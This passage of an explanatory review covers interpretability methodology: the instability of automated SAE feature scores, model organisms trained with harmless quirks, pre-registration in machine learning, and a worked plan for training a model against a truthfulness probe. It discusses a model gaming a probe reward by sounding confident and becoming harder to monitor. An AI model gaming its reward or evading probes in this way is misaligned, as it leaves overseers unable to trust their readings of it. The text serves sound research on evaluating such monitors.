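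Mahale had fixed the analysis in advance and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. The study still shows why a registered analysis shouldn't be the only one. When all sizes were pooled, the discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones. An additional breakdown by size reversed that conclusion, because large random circuits can produce only one statement, so their statements never differ.

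### Choices in scoring SAE features

The automated scores for SAE features depend on similar choices. In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used four scores:

- Simulation: a language model predicts the feature's activation on each token from its description.
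- Detection: the model picks out the passages that activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the model judges whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate it.
- Purity: the model checks whether strong activations all fit one concept.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. These are the results for Pythia-160M, a small language model:

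| Score | New random draw of examples | Different body of text | Different model writes the description | Description reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Purity | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The first column is the most worrying, because few analysts would think of a random draw of examples as a choice. On three of the four scores, the ten best features from two draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or less. A low figure in the second column is easier to excuse, since a feature for computer code will rarely activate on encyclopedia text, but scores were also unstable between two collections of ordinary web text.

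SAE design explained much less of the variation than these choices did. For simulation on Pythia, design accounted for less than 7% of the variation and the random draw for 59%. Some comparisons of designs can still be informative, because noise in single features largely cancels in an average over hundreds of them. But averages still depend on the choice of text, which moved the mean simulation score from 0.57 to 0.71.

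van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check that researchers can run before interpreting any scores. They repeat the evaluation several times while varying one factor, preferably the random draw. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lists of top features overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. Their reporting checklist asks for the text used, how the examples were chosen, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability.

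An ICC of 0.5 is a low pass mark because it means that errors vary as much as true quality does, as in the earlier example where half of the top feature's lead over the average was error. A developer who keeps features because of their scores would need a higher ICC. The check also measures only reliability, so a judge that always gives higher scores to short, tidy descriptions could pass easily.

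### The same behaviour with different scores

Developers often test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to behave oddly. The choice of training method matters a great deal. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues built 61 model organisms from two small language models, using seven training methods. Some were trained to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, others to favour Italian food or to bring up submarines whenever the subject was military.

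A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. On held-out prompts, nearly all the models had rates within six percentage points of a reference model's. The researchers then applied four interpretability tools, including the activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator that did not know the quirk guessed it from the oracle's answers, and a separate judge scored the guess.

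The scores varied widely between training methods despite the matched behaviour, and the ranking of methods changed from one quirk to another. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the spread. The 96 "students" that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were the hardest to read. With the oracle, the investigator identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students of trained models, compared with 41.1% in models trained on the quirk directly.

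When a developer has shaped a model, this weakens the link between a tool's reading and the model's behaviour. If a tool finds less sign of a bad habit after training, the habit may be rarer or merely harder to detect. A tool's makers could also make it look better by validating it only on model organisms whose quirks are easy to detect. Szablewski and colleagues recommend using several training methods and reporting how often each model shows its quirk. Their models had only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

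### Attempts to pre-register machine-learning studies

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, made the case for registered reports in language processing, and conference workshops in 2019 and 2021 tried pre-registration out. In 2023, Søgaard and colleagues saw no sign that the workshops had changed practice.

The usual defence in machine learning is a test set that researchers use once. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argue that this still leaves the analyst too many choices. In one of their examples, a model of how widely social media posts spread is close to 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, but explains about 35% of the variation in how many it will get. A researcher who tries both measures can publish the more flattering result without misusing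 the test set.

Their remedy is a two-part form. Researchers describe the question, data and measures before training, then record the finished model and any changes of plan before testing. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use it in a task that involved predicting depression among teenagers. Several had to be reminded to commit to a plan rather than list options. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, half described steps that would have reused the test data.

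By 2026, individual researchers were registering interpretability studies, and many of their predictions failed:

- *Not One Belief* (2026) predicted that a frozen probe would be better than a model's stated confidence at showing whether its answer would survive misleading pressure. The advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. A second prediction also failed, and the paper labels nearly everything else as exploratory.
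- *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of SAE features in Gemma and found the reverse.
- *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) made fourteen predictions, of which seven held, four failed and three had mixed results.
- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) listed seven results that would count as refutations. Two of them occurred.

These papers are good evidence that a written prediction makes failure harder to hide. They can't show how often such predictions fail across the field, because they don't include researchers who never published their plans.

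Most of the records are also weaker than a public registration. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) states that its plan was a dated file in the project's own records. A researcher could keep several such files and publish the one that matched the results. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) shows that public registration is practical, since its plan was posted on the Open Science Framework and specified even the graphics card.

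### A plan for a model trained on a probe reward

Suppose a developer wants a language model to make fewer false statements and will reward it when a probe reads its statements as true. A plan could look like this, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| Item | What the developer records before training |
|---|---|
| Shaping method | A linear probe on layer 20, fitted to statements that a language model has labelled true or false |
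| Reserved grader | People who check claims against reference works, without knowing which model wrote them |
| Null baseline | The same training with a probe fitted to shuffled labels |
| Training runs | Three with the real probe and three with shuffled labels; the developer grades the last version of each |
| Test material | One randomly chosen claim from each model's answer to each of 1,000 new prompts |
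| Main measure | The share of checked claims that are false |
| Threshold for success | The average is at least 3 points lower than the baseline's, and every probe-trained model beats every baseline model |
| Inflation | The improvement according to the training probe minus the improvement according to the checkers |
| Safeguard | The result counts as a failure if the models make over 10% fewer claims per answer than the baseline |

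Each line of the pre-registration removes one of the analyst's choices. Grading the last version prevents the developer from picking the most honest-looking one afterwards. Taking one claim per answer avoids counting the same mistake several times, and the safeguard stops a model from succeeding by saying less. If the real labels made no difference, all three probe-trained models would beat all three baseline models in only one of 20 experiments. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that without a numerical threshold, researchers can quietly weaken a failed claim until it fits the data.

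To measure inflation, the developer sets the probe's cut-off before training, so that it flags about as many of the original model's claims as are false. Suppose the probe flags 20% of the baseline models' claims, and the checkers also find 20% false. In the probe-trained models, the probe flags 6% and the checkers find 15% false. The training has succeeded, because false claims fell by 5 points. But the share flagged by the probe fell by 14 points, so 9 of those points, nearly two-thirds, are inflation. If the checkers had found 19% false, the training would have failed, and 13 of the 14 points would have been inflation. The plan could count any gap of more than 3 points as inflation worth reporting.

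The developer may also want to know whether the reward has made the model harder to monitor. The model-organism study suggests comparing the probe-trained model with one that makes false claims equally often but was trained another way, for instance by imitating corrected answers. If new probes work worse on the probe-trained model, the difference can't be due to its rate of false claims.

The developer files the second part after training but before the checkers begin. In it, the developer identifies the six final models, lists every change to the plan and states whether anyone has already seen the checkers' verdicts. If the result is a failure, another attempt needs new prompts and a new plan, and the developer reports both attempts.

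### A registered plan can still be circular

Suppose the developer instead names a second linear probe as the grader and fits it to the same labels. The language model that supplied those labels tends to mark false statements as true when they sound confident. Both probes learn this error, and the reward pushes the model being trained to sound confident. The second probe then flags fewer statements, and the result passes the threshold. The model may be no more truthful, even though the developer followed the plan exactly and hid nothing.

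Registration would not have helped with the toy network either. Its developer could have publicly predicted that the frozen probe's accuracy would fall to chance, and been right, while the network gave the same false answers. That prediction is falsifiable and reproducible, as Lee and colleagues require of interpretability claims, but it concerns the probe's reading, not the network's behaviour.

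A pre-registered plan can at least expose circularity if it lists everything the shaping and grading methods share, including data, explanation method, metric and any language model used as a judge. Reviewers of a registered report would see that list before the training run, when the grader is still easy to replace.
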